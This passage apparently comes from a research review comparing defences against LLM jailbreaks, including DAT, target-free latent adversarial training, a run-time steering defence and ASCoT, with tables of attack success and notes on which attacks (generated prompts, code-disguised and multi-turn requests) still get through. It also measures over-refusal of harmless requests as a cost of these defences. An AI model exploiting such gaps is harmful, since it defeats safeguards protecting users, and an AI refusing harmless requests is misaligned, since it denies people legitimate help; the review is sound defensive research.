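| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
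| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

LAT, CAT and MixAT had never trained on generated prompts, so this was a fair test against an unseen attack, and all three did badly. LAT failed on 94% of requests, compared with 98% for the original model. The perturbations that completely stopped Best-of-N gave almost no protection against fluent prompts written to fit an answer. MixAT's 40 persuasion strategies helped somewhat more, but MixAT still failed on 77% of requests.

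By contrast, the model trained on generated prompts without perturbations did well against new generated prompts, but Best-of-N still broke it on 88% of requests and GCG on 20%. Adding perturbations cut these rates to 0% and 8%. On Llama 3, then, neither perturbations nor the 1,600 varied written attacks replaced the other.

Training on more prompts per behaviour improved protection. When Hu and colleagues went from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while the XSTest score stayed at about 40%. The table gives 32% for a DAT model that also used 16 prompts per behaviour, because that figure comes from a different training run. These similar runs differ by ten points, which is a reason to read smaller gaps in the table cautiously.

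They also tested whether the choice of the 16 prompts mattered by training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000. Generated prompts then succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 54% after training on just one effective prompt. They conclude that the training prompts must come from the natural region of language where harmful answers are likely.

The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that training on attacks that work is better than training on ones that don't. The 16 worst prompts fail even against an undefended model, so many of them are probably not attacks at all. To find out whether natural prompts are better than other working attacks, Hu and colleagues would have needed a third model, trained on 16 successful PAIR or GCG prompts per behaviour.

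### A test that resembles the training data

Nearly all of DAT's advantage over CAT in any-attack rate (36% versus 88%) comes from one attack, which uses the same method that produced DAT's training prompts. DAT was already trained on this style of prompt, just as R2D2 was trained against GCG.

Most of the test requests were new to the model, because DAT's training used behaviours from HarmBench and most JailbreakBench requests appear only in JailbreakBench. The result therefore shows that DAT can generalise to new requests in a familiar style. This generalisation is useful because attackers can also download diffusion models, but the result doesn't show that DAT will resist a new style.

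The other four attacks are a better guide. In table order, they succeeded on 4%, 13%, 0% and 0% of requests against CAT, and on 8%, 8%, 0% and 2% against DAT. PAIR succeeded on five fewer requests against DAT than against CAT, and GCG succeeded on four more. With 100 requests and one run, either difference could easily be due to chance.

Without the generated prompts, each any-attack rate would lie between the highest of the other four rates and their sum:

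| Training | Lowest possible rate without generated prompts (%) | Highest possible rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | 15 | 25 |
| CAT | 13 | 17 |
| DAT | 8 | 18 |
| MixAT | 4 | 10 |

DAT would score at most nine points better than CAT, and might score slightly worse. MixAT would probably come first. The finding that CAT, LAT and MixAT have a large gap in their coverage still holds. DAT has filled one known gap, but whether its wider set of prompts also protects against unknown attacks remains open.

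Hu and colleagues got a stronger result on Qwen2.5 14B, where the any-attack rate was 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. PAIR succeeded on 14% of requests against CAT and on none against DAT, a gap too large to be chance. But this time DAT's inner step ran for 40 rounds and CAT's for 20, so the better protection against PAIR could come from the longer search, the generated prompts or both.

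A harder test would use a better generator than LLaDA-8B, which supplied the training data. Lüdke and colleagues used one trained on about nine times as much text, and they mention later work that tunes a generator specifically to produce harmful prompts. Resisting attacks like these would be better evidence that DAT covers natural prompts in general, not just the ones LLaDA-8B tends to write.

The number of attempts matters here too. Hu and colleagues used a dataset of 1,024 generated prompts but don't say whether that was the number per request or the total. If it was the total, they tried only about ten prompts per request, and a persistent attacker would do better than 32%.

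#### The cost in harmless requests

On Llama 3, DAT's extra protection against generated prompts did not lower its XSTest score, which matched CAT's 46.4%. Training on generated prompts without perturbations gave a score of 53.6%, so the perturbations seem to account for part of the over-refusal.

The original Qwen model answered 74.8% of the harmless requests. That fell to 54.4% after training with CAT, 46.4% with DAT and 38.8% with MixAT. DAT also lowered the model's ARC-Easy score from 86.2% to 81.6%, while CAT and MixAT barely changed it.

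Hu and colleagues trained more versions of Llama 3 with different KL weights and numbers of search steps. Across these settings, DAT gave a better trade-off between robustness and answering harmless requests than CAT or MixAT. One version answered nearly as many harmless requests as the original model and was still about as robust as the earlier defences. But they measured robustness only against generated prompts, so this comparison favours DAT for the same reason the any-attack rate does.

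#### An outside test, with translated requests

Hu and colleagues did not test DAT on past-tense or translated requests, their main examples of poor coverage. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested DAT in a comparison that included translated requests but no generated prompts. The scores are average StrongREJECT ratings multiplied by 100, not success rates.

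| Llama 3 8B | GCG | TAP | Few-shot | Translated requests | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 38.4 |
| DAT | 3.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 27.4 |

DAT and targeted LAT were almost equally robust to these attacks, and neither helped much against requests hidden in code. The clearest difference was in over-refusal, where DAT did better by 11 points. But on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, DAT beat LAT on TAP by about five points, so the generated prompts may give other models some protection against reworded requests.

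DAT had no clear advantage on translation, although it should have had one if wider coverage solved the problem. One reason may be that LLaDA-8B generated prompts to match English answers, and probably wrote few in other languages. The original model also scored only 10, which left little room for improvement.

Low scores on translated requests are hard to interpret. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 harmless answers that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave in Chinese and Hindi. Only 40% were real refusals, and in about half, the model had avoided the required language or failed to produce a proper answer. Some of the apparent safety of both DAT and LAT in other languages may therefore come from poor comprehension. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test past-tense requests either.

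## Making the perturbations themselves diverse

DAT widened its coverage by adding prompts. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen and colleagues used only plain harmful requests and varied the perturbations instead. They argue that earlier latent methods train against too few kinds of harmful answer. A real jailbreak may get a model to comply outright, play a character, write code or reply in another language. Targeted LAT pushes each request towards one fixed harmful answer, and ReFAT, which removes a single direction, tends to produce plain compliance. Neither method does much to train the model to resist the other kinds.

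The criticism is somewhat overstated. Chen and colleagues describe targeted LAT as adding one vector, but the original version searched for a separate vector at every token position in four layers, and it used a different harmful answer for each request. It lacked variety within a single request. They also measured diversity only for their own adversary, so their study doesn't show how narrow earlier adversaries are.

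There is separate evidence that one direction is too few for ReFAT. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find several directions that control refusal. They also found cones of such directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions with positive weights controls refusal. Removing any of these directions is a way to make the model comply, but ReFAT trains against removing only one.

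### Sixty-four directions at once

The new inner step resembles earlier work in interpretability. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) added a vector at an early layer and adjusted it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, without specifying what the change should be. One such vector made a small model reason step by step, which raised its accuracy on an arithmetic task from 11% to 63%.

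They also trained 32 perpendicular vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using one harmful request. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model give real instructions, and two others made it answer as if the request were about a fantasy game. Random vectors of the same size had little effect. A reader of the post described the method as LAT's adversary without the training, and the authors roughly agreed.

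Chen and colleagues put a similar search inside a training loop:

1. Start with 64 random vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another.
2. Add one of them, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations at layer 10 for every token of a harmful request. Record how far the activations at layer 20 move.
3. Average this shift over eight harmful requests. Do the same for the other 63 vectors.
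4. Adjust all the vectors together for ten rounds to make the average shifts large and different from one another.
5. Train the model for 20 steps to refuse harmful requests under these vectors and to answer harmless ones as the original model would. Then start again with new random vectors.

The choice of these two layers is based on the assumption that early layers mostly represent what a text means, while later layers determine how the model will respond. The method is "target-free" because the search never uses a harmful answer.

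Step 4 needs a single number that captures both size and variety. Chen and colleagues used the nuclear norm. If C is the matrix whose columns are the average shifts c₁ to c₆₄, and σᵢ are its singular values, then

$$\|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i \;\le\; \sum_k \|c_k\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only when all the shifts are perpendicular. For two shifts of the same length a, separated by an angle φ, the norm is

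$$a\left(\sqrt{1+|\cos\varphi|} + \sqrt{1-|\cos\varphi|}\right)$$

Two parallel shifts of length 3 therefore score 4.24, and two perpendicular ones score 6. At 60 degrees the score is already 5.80, so making the shifts exactly perpendicular adds little. Larger shifts can also make up for a lack of variety, since two parallel shifts of length 4.24 score 6 as well. Two shifts in opposite directions score the same as two parallel ones, though they would probably affect the model very differently.

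Averaging over requests also makes the search favour vectors that have much the same effect on every request. If a vector moves one request by 3 in some direction and another by 3 in the opposite direction, the average shift is zero.

Perpendicular shifts don't necessarily produce different behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction can alter the effect of another even when the two are perpendicular, because later layers mix them. The nuclear norm also doesn't measure harm. The model starts by refusing, so a large change is likely to stop the refusal, but the model might then write gibberish, as could happen with untargeted LAT. The only way to tell is to read the output.

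### Do different directions give different answers?

Chen and colleagues measured the variety of the answers with semantic entropy. They collected the model's answers to one request under all the vectors and used a second model to convert each answer into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then grouped answers with similar meanings. If p_m is the share of answers in group m, the semantic entropy is

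$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

The score is 0 if every answer means the same thing. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two meanings and 2.08 if they split evenly among eight. Paraphrases of the same answer should fall into one group, so they don't inflate the score.

Chen and colleagues tracked both this measure and the effective rank of the shifts during one inner search. The effective rank is the squared nuclear norm divided by the sum of the shifts' squared lengths. For the two shifts in the example above, it is 1 if they are parallel and 2 if they are perpendicular. For 64 shifts, it can range from 1 to 64.

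| Round of the search | Effective rank | Harmful answers (%) | Entropy among harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random vectors) | 55.4 | 17 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 30 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 72 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 70 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 42.3 | 67 | 0.70 |

The random vectors produced the most varied shifts, but the model still usually refused. The first round of the search made the shifts much more alike, and later rounds recovered only part of the lost variety. Chen and colleagues proved that a step up the gradient of the nuclear norm can't lower the effective rank, but the proof applies when the search can change the shifts directly. In practice, the search can change only the vectors at layer 10, and the network determines the resulting shifts.

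By the end, about two thirds of the answers were harmful, so the search had found real failures rather than gibberish. Different vectors led to role play, code and other languages. However, an entropy of 0.70 is about what two equally common meanings would give, so the 64 vectors produced a modest range of harmful answers to each request on average. Part of the rise in entropy may also come from the larger number of harmful answers, because the random vectors produced few and a request with only one has zero entropy.

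Finding all 64 vectors takes about 0.8 seconds (0.012 seconds each), close to the 0.85 seconds that targeted LAT needs to find one. But the model has to process all 64 versions in parallel, which takes about 64 times as much memory for activations.

### Scores against seven attacks

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the test, and used no written jailbreaks. The test included attacks described in earlier sections, as well as GPTFuzz, which mutates hand-written templates; a few-shot attack, in which a language model writes new prompts from a few examples; translated requests; and CodeChameleon, which encrypts a request and presents it as a programming task. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores multiplied by 100.

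| Model | Training | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | Few-shot | Multilingual | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 49.9 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 25.7 | 18.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 19.9 |
| | ReFAT | 6.2 | 15.1 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 18.9 |
| | Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 11.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 |
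| | Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 |
| | ReFAT | 5.7 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 18.7 |
| | Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 63.3 | 65.5 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 25.9 |
| | Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 22.8 |
| | ReFAT | 8.9 | 17.6 | 7.0 | 10.3 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 22.3 |
| | Target-free LAT | 3.2 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |

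The methods differ most on the code attack. On Qwen, target-free LAT lowered the attack's score from 23.3 to 6.3, while targeted LAT lowered it only to 19.9, DAT to 19.4 despite its more varied prompts, and ReFAT to 18.9. The older methods handled translated requests much better. Targeted LAT cut that score from 15.8 to 6.4, and target-free LAT cut it to 3.7.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the code result comes from vectors that made the model answer in code during training. That is plausible, but such vectors change how the model answers, whereas CodeChameleon disguises the question. Retraining without those vectors would have tested the explanation.

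In its own study, DeepRefusal nearly eliminated CodeAttack, a different code attack, on Llama 3. But in Chen and colleagues' tests it scored 19.1 against CodeChameleon, hardly better than the original model's 22.3. Protection against one way of hiding a request in code evidently doesn't guarantee protection against another, though the version they trained may also have been weaker than the one in the DeepRefusal study.

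On Llama 3, the new method scored 7.5 against the few-shot attack, slightly worse than the 6.8 that targeted LAT and DAT both scored. Nearly three quarters of its overall lead over DAT on that model came from the code attack alone. On the other two models, its lead was spread across more attacks.

Fluent rewording was again hard to stop. TAP had the highest score of any attack on Qwen and Mistral after target-free training, and DAT was close behind on Qwen, at 12.7 against 11.6. Chen and colleagues did not test the prompts generated from harmful answers that had broken targeted LAT on 94% of requests, so it is hard to say whether varied perturbations have closed the largest known gap in LAT's coverage.

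The GCG scores may also be too low. Chen and colleagues generated a response to each attack prompt, but don't say whether they ran GCG's search separately on each trained model. If they reused suffixes found for the original model, the test was weaker.

### Harmless requests

More protection usually brings more over-refusal, but here the new method did better than its rivals on two of the three models. These are the percentages of harmless OR-Bench requests that each model refused:

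| Model | Original | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | DAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6 | 21.5 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 | 38.4 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 27.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.2 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

One likely reason is that target-free LAT also adds its vectors to harmless requests during training, and the model must still answer them normally. Targeted LAT and ReFAT perturb only harmful requests, so a model trained with them could partly learn to refuse whenever its activations look disturbed.

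The training data may be another reason. It included 1,000 borderline requests from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test requests, though Chen and colleagues kept the two sets separate. They used the same base models and adapter settings for every method but don't say whether the other methods also trained on these borderline requests. ReFAT's original study had a similar overlap with XSTest.

The models kept most of their ordinary ability after training. The largest drop in average accuracy on the academic tests was Qwen's, from 79.4% to 76.8%. For all three models, a judge comparing everyday answers preferred the trained version over the original 47% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

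### Is it the variety or the number?

To find out what caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues learned 512 vectors for Qwen and trained four versions of the model: one with no perturbation, one with a single targeted vector, one with the 64 vectors least like one another, and one with all 512. The single vector helped somewhat, and both larger sets helped much more. The set of 64 worked as well as the full 512.

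Chen and colleagues conclude that the variety of the directions, rather than their number, makes the model robust. The experiment does show that the other 448 vectors added almost nothing. But it did not test 64 similar vectors, or 64 picked at random. If 64 random ones had also matched the full set, selecting for variety would have made no difference.

This is a real possibility because, in another experiment, they varied the number of vectors from 16 to 512 without selecting for dissimilarity, and most of the gain in robustness came between 16 and 64. Sixty-four vectors from an ordinary search may therefore be about as good as 512. The comparison with targeted LAT has a similar gap, because it changes both the number of vectors and whether the search has a target. Testing a single untargeted vector would have separated the two effects.

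The method also needs careful tuning. On Qwen, the best strength λ was 15. Weaker vectors drew out fewer harmful answers, while stronger ones made the adversary less effective and increased over-refusal. Llama and Mistral used a strength of 1.5, so a developer could not simply copy the setting to a new model. The strength and the batch size of eight requests per search were also the settings that gave the best jailbreak scores in the tuning experiments. If those experiments used the same attacks as the main test, the reported scores are somewhat inflated.

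### Simulated jailbreaks for a run-time defence

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even 64 vectors are limited, because adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line. They expect the states that real jailbreaks produce to form a more complicated, curved region, which a finite set of local steps can only approximate. They suggest perturbations that depend on the input or combine in non-linear ways.

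*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, also simulates jailbroken activations without using known jailbreaks. But it trains a separate steering mechanism to change the language model's activations as the model runs, rather than retraining the model itself. The paper reports attack success rates mostly below 5% across three models and six families of attack.

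Earlier run-time defences often added a fixed refusal direction to the activations, which can make a model refuse harmless requests too. *AlphaSteer*, another run-time defence, tries to reduce this problem. Defences that learn from known attacks can also be weaker against new ones. According to Papernotes' summary of *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B kept StrongREJECT scores between 1.8 and 8.4 for attacks in its training data, but scores rose above 30 for unseen families.

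The new defence trains a small network to score each activation, with high scores for activations where the model refuses. At run time, the defence moves the current activation a few steps in the direction that raises the score. Training makes the score steep around simulated jailbreaks and nearly flat around harmless activations, so harmless activations hardly move. Throughout training, the adversary keeps searching for simulated jailbreaks that the network handles badly.

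Papernotes also describes a comparison that bears directly on the criticism of targeted LAT. One version of the adversary aimed for answers that opened with agreement, and another had no target. The study measured how much of a simulated activation h lay within the space that real jailbreaks from one family spanned:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\|P h\|^2}{\|h\|^2}$$

P keeps only the part of h inside that space, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. With a target, coverage soon stopped growing and attack scores stopped falling. Without one, coverage kept rising for all six families of attack and the scores kept falling. This is better evidence for dropping the target than the experiment on Qwen, because the defence was the same in both cases, but it doesn't prove that coverage caused the improvement. Both could have changed as training went on.

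The new defence was only slightly safer than targeted LAT. Its average StrongREJECT score on Llama 3 was 4.0, against 5.1 for targeted LAT, and the differences on Mistral and Qwen were similar. These averages suggest that the "success rates" in the paper's abstract may be StrongREJECT scores. The difference was larger on harmless requests, where the new defence refused 16% to 23% of those in OR-Bench, compared with 30% to 80% for LAT and another fine-tuning method. But Chen and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 4.7% for LAT on Mistral, so the size of this advantage depends heavily on how the LAT model is trained.

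A run-time defence is easy to adjust or switch off, which suits a company that hosts its own model. But if anyone can download the model's weights, a user can leave the steering out. The defence also has to compute several steps for each activation. The steering method of Assogba and colleagues takes less computation to run because it only adds one fixed vector once the settings are chosen, but it needs examples of jailbreaks to learn from.

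The run-time study also tested adaptive attackers. On Mistral, ordinary GCG prompts scored 7.1 against the defence, according to Papernotes. The score rose to 12.6 when the attacker optimised the suffix against the defended model, and to 15.5 when the attacker also tried to flatten the steering network's slope. Undefended Mistral scored 63.3, the same GCG score that Chen and colleagues report, which suggests that the two studies used the same ready-made prompts. If so, a fresh GCG search would probably score higher than 3.2 against Mistral with target-free LAT.

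## The text-based rival: training on combinations of attack skills

DAT added more prompts to its training, and target-free LAT added more varied perturbations. A third option is to train on a better collection of written attacks, without perturbing activations. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026), Dabas, Huynh and colleagues argue that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from earlier ones. If they are right, a model that learns to refuse many combinations of old techniques should also refuse attacks that nobody has written yet.

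### From attacks to a dictionary of skills

Dabas and colleagues call these techniques skills. One example is giving a harmful request an academic purpose. PAP, the persuasion attack from January 2024, uses this skill, and so does AutoDAN-Turbo, a later attack in which a language model finds its own strategies. A list of skills would include this technique only once, even though a list of attacks would have separate entries for PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo.

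They built the dictionary in four steps:

1. Collect jailbreak prompts from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, along with the plain requests behind them.
2. Use an automated pipeline to compare each pair and list the skills that the jailbreak adds. This produced 16,901 skills, many of them near-duplicates.
3. Compress the skills from papers before 15 August 2024 into about 397 basic ones, called primitives.
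4. Have a language model write a readable description of each primitive.

Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary without the attacks from after 15 August, so they could use them to test whether old skills explain new attacks.

The standard way to do this kind of compression is to represent each skill as a vector s and approximate it with a weighted sum of dictionary entries dⱼ:

$$\min_{w}\; \Big\|s - \sum_j w_j d_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

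The first term measures how much of the skill the entries fail to explain. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the explanation is sparse (it uses only a few entries). A larger λ gives a sparser explanation.

Suppose the dictionary has two entries, (1, 0, 0) for an academic purpose and (0, 1, 0) for a request to write code. A skill at (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) is 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second, with a small remainder of (0, 0, 0.1). A skill at (0.1, 0.1, 1) has a remainder of (0, 0, 1), which is almost the whole vector. The large remainder is a sign that the skill is new. But the developer can't tell from it what an attack using that skill would do to a model, and still has no example to train on.

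### How well old skills explain new attacks

According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, explaining a skill from a later attack took only about five to seven primitives on average. The score for the quality of these explanations rose as the dictionary took in more attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, probably out of 5. Dabas and colleagues interpret this plateau as evidence that successive attacks add less and less that is new.

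There are about 5 trillion ways to choose six of the dictionary's 397 entries, so these combinations could probably describe many kinds of persuasive or unusual writing that have nothing to do with jailbreaks. A high score is therefore strong evidence of reuse only if new jailbreaks score much higher than, say, the techniques in ordinary advertising.

Describing an attack is also easier than resisting it. "Adds an optimised string of tokens" accurately describes every GCG attack, but it doesn't contain the string that breaks a particular model. In the MixAT study, GCG still succeeded more than half the time against Llama 3 and Zephyr models trained on unperturbed paraphrases. A dictionary of skills may be similarly weak against attacks that depend on a model's particular weights.

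The later attacks also came soon after the cut-off. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 attack papers with dates that span the same two years. If these are the same 32, 26 came out before the cut-off and the other six between 2 October and 18 November 2024. Researchers read one another's papers and test their attacks on the same models, so some reuse of skills over three months is unsurprising. Language models that generate attacks may also have learned from published jailbreaks. The test is good evidence that old skills can describe academic attacks from the next few months, but a really new attack could still use skills that aren't in the dictionary.

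*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside source, supports the more modest claim that jailbreaks combine techniques. It describes a typical jailbreak as several distinct techniques, one that carries the harmful request and others that strengthen it or change its form. This doesn't imply that the number of techniques is small or that the list is nearly complete.

Academic papers may also give a skewed picture of real attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers. The dictionary would already include ciphers, because the list from Kang and colleagues has a cipher attack from August 2023. But a training set that follows the mix of techniques in academic papers might contain too few of them. A harder test of the hypothesis would be to build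 the dictionary from papers and try to explain the testers' private attacks with it.

### Training on combinations

Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT) turns the dictionary into training data:

1. Take a plain harmful request.
2. Choose several primitives from the dictionary.
3. Rewrite the request so that one prompt uses all of them. For example, a prompt might both appeal to authority and ask for code.
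4. Train the model to refuse the rewritten prompt, then repeat with other requests and other combinations.

With x for the request, K for the chosen set of skills, c(x, K) for the rewritten prompt and y for a refusal, the part of the training that concerns harmful requests is roughly

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{K}\big[-\log f_\theta\big(y \mid c(x, K)\big)\big]$$

ASCoT's training averages over sampled combinations, whereas LAT's inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation it can find. The sample therefore has to be varied enough to include the combinations that matter. It can't include every combination, since 397 primitives give 78,606 pairs and more than 10 million sets of three. Like LAT, ASCoT depends on the model generalising from what it was trained on.

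ASCoT's written attacks are much more varied than MixAT's, which drew on 40 persuasion strategies. ASCoT's dictionary has about ten times as many entries and also covers techniques other than persuasion, such as asking for code.

Dabas and colleagues report that training Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B with ASCoT made both models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, while keeping over-refusal low. Training on combinations of more skills also helped against more complex attacks, so training on one skill at a time was not enough.

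They also compared an ASCoT model with two closed reasoning models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode and OpenAI's o4-mini. The ASCoT model was competitive with both and safer than o4-mini against most families of attack, with similar over-refusal, which is a good result for a small open model. But it had been trained specifically on the dictionary's techniques, which came from earlier jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't show that ASCoT is better than the closed models' own safety training in general.

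#### Compared with latent training

Two of the widest comparisons of latent methods, by Hu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, did not include ASCoT, so they can't show whether it works better than LAT.

Comparing scores across separate studies would be especially misleading here. The list from Kang and colleagues includes GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, CodeAttack and CodeChameleon, all from before the cut-off. Studies of latent adversarial training use these attacks as unseen tests, but ASCoT probably drew training skills from them. A fair comparison would need the same base model for both methods, and attacks that neither had drawn on.

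### More skills or more examples?

A larger collection of attacks usually contains more prompts and more skills, so either could explain an improvement. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the number of prompts fixed and changing how many skills the prompts cover. Dabas and colleagues conclude that covering more skills is key to defending against new attacks, and that adding data alone is not enough.

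*TRIDENT* (2025) provides separate evidence that training on varied attacks makes a model safer. It compared three training sets built on the same harmful requests. The first put every request in the past tense, the second used a single automated rewriting attack, and the third used a range of tactics. Llama 3.1 8B was safest after training on the third set. Because the requests were the same, the difference probably came from how the prompts presented them.

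Kang and colleagues went further and used the model's activations to decide which written attacks counted as different. They ran 1,494 jailbreak prompts through Mistral 7B and recorded the layer-15 activation at the last token of each prompt. When they plotted these activations in two dimensions, prompts from different attack families were often close together.

That overlap is encouraging for LAT too, because LAT works best if very different texts produce similar activations. But a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, because points that look close may be far apart in the thousands of dimensions the plot leaves out.

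To choose training prompts, Kang and colleagues kept 25 dimensions, which preserved 73% of the variation. They then repeatedly added the prompt that was farthest from everything already in the set:

$$i_{t+1} = \arg\max_i\; \min_{j \in S_t} \|z_i - z_j\|_2$$

Here zᵢ is the position of prompt i in the 25 dimensions and S_t is the set of prompts chosen so far. If four prompts lay at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and the set started with the one at 0, the rule would add 10 next and then 2. A random choice would be more likely to include neighbouring prompts, from which the model would learn much the same thing. Chen and colleagues similarly kept the 64 vectors least like one another.

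The table shows how many of 2,000 attack prompts the trained model explicitly refused. WildJailbreak is a public set of jailbreak prompts. The other test uses combinations of two to five attack skills from Dabas and colleagues.

| Attack prompts in training | WildJailbreak, chosen by activations | WildJailbreak, chosen at random | Skill combinations, chosen by activations | Skill combinations, chosen at random |
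|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Choosing prompts by activations did better in all 12 comparisons, but never by more than 37 refusals out of 2,000. The comparisons aren't independent, since the selection rule only adds prompts and each larger set probably contains the smaller ones. Kang and colleagues say the method helped most when there were few training prompts, but on both tests the gap in refusals was largest with 100 prompts.

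At this scale, the number of prompts mattered far more than how carefully they were chosen. Increasing the random prompts from 50 to 100 raised refusals of skill combinations from 169 to 905, while choosing the 100 prompts more carefully added only another 35. A larger random set also covers more skills, so this doesn't refute the claim about coverage. Even the best model explicitly refused less than half of the skill combinations and only a quarter of the WildJailbreak prompts.

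All the training sets here were tiny, and the results may differ with thousands of prompts. Once a set contains many examples of each common skill, another example of those skills probably adds little, and an example of a missing skill may help more.

### Attacks over several turns

Most tests of latent training use a single message, but a real attacker can read the model's reply and try again in the same conversation. Such multi-turn attacks are a useful test of transfer, because targeted LAT perturbs the activations of single requests, and a long conversation adds many token positions that the training never covered.

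*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that skilled people attacking over several turns broke a LAT-trained Llama 3 8B on 75.4% of 240 harmful requests, while six automated single-turn attacks together broke it on 10.0%. Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing the two figures. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and the people had different access to the model than the automated attacks did. Still, the people could not use the model's internals, as some of the automated attacks could, and both human reviewers and a language model had to confirm each human success.

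The same study tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, a method that teaches a model to disrupt its own internal states when it starts to produce harmful content. The automated attacks together broke it on 8.3% of requests, almost the same as for LAT, but people broke it on 51.7%, which was 24 percentage points lower than for LAT. Differences in skill between the people attacking each model may explain part of this gap. Even so, two defences that score almost the same against automated attacks can evidently perform very differently against people.

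The people were more adaptable than the programs and could also use several turns, so it's unclear from the study which advantage mattered more. Later automated tests suggest that extra turns alone can be enough, although those tests were of circuit breakers rather than LAT. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), an automated multi-turn attack succeeded on 54.2% of attempts against a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B. In the original study of that defence, unseen single-turn attacks had an average success rate of 3.8%.

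*D-Judge* (2026) found that circuit breakers gave more protection. On Llama 3 8B, they reduced the average success rate of five automated multi-turn attacks from 45.6% for the undefended model to 17.0%. The two studies used different attacks and requests, so the difference between 17.0% and 54.2% doesn't mean that circuit breakers have improved.

D-Judge itself is a defence that rewrites the model's answers without changing their meaning, to disrupt the scoring program that guides an automated attack from one turn to the next. It lowered the average to 10.7% on its own and to 3.0% with circuit breakers. Automated multi-turn attacks therefore depend heavily on that scoring program. Skilled human attackers can judge the answers themselves, so these low rates may not apply to them.
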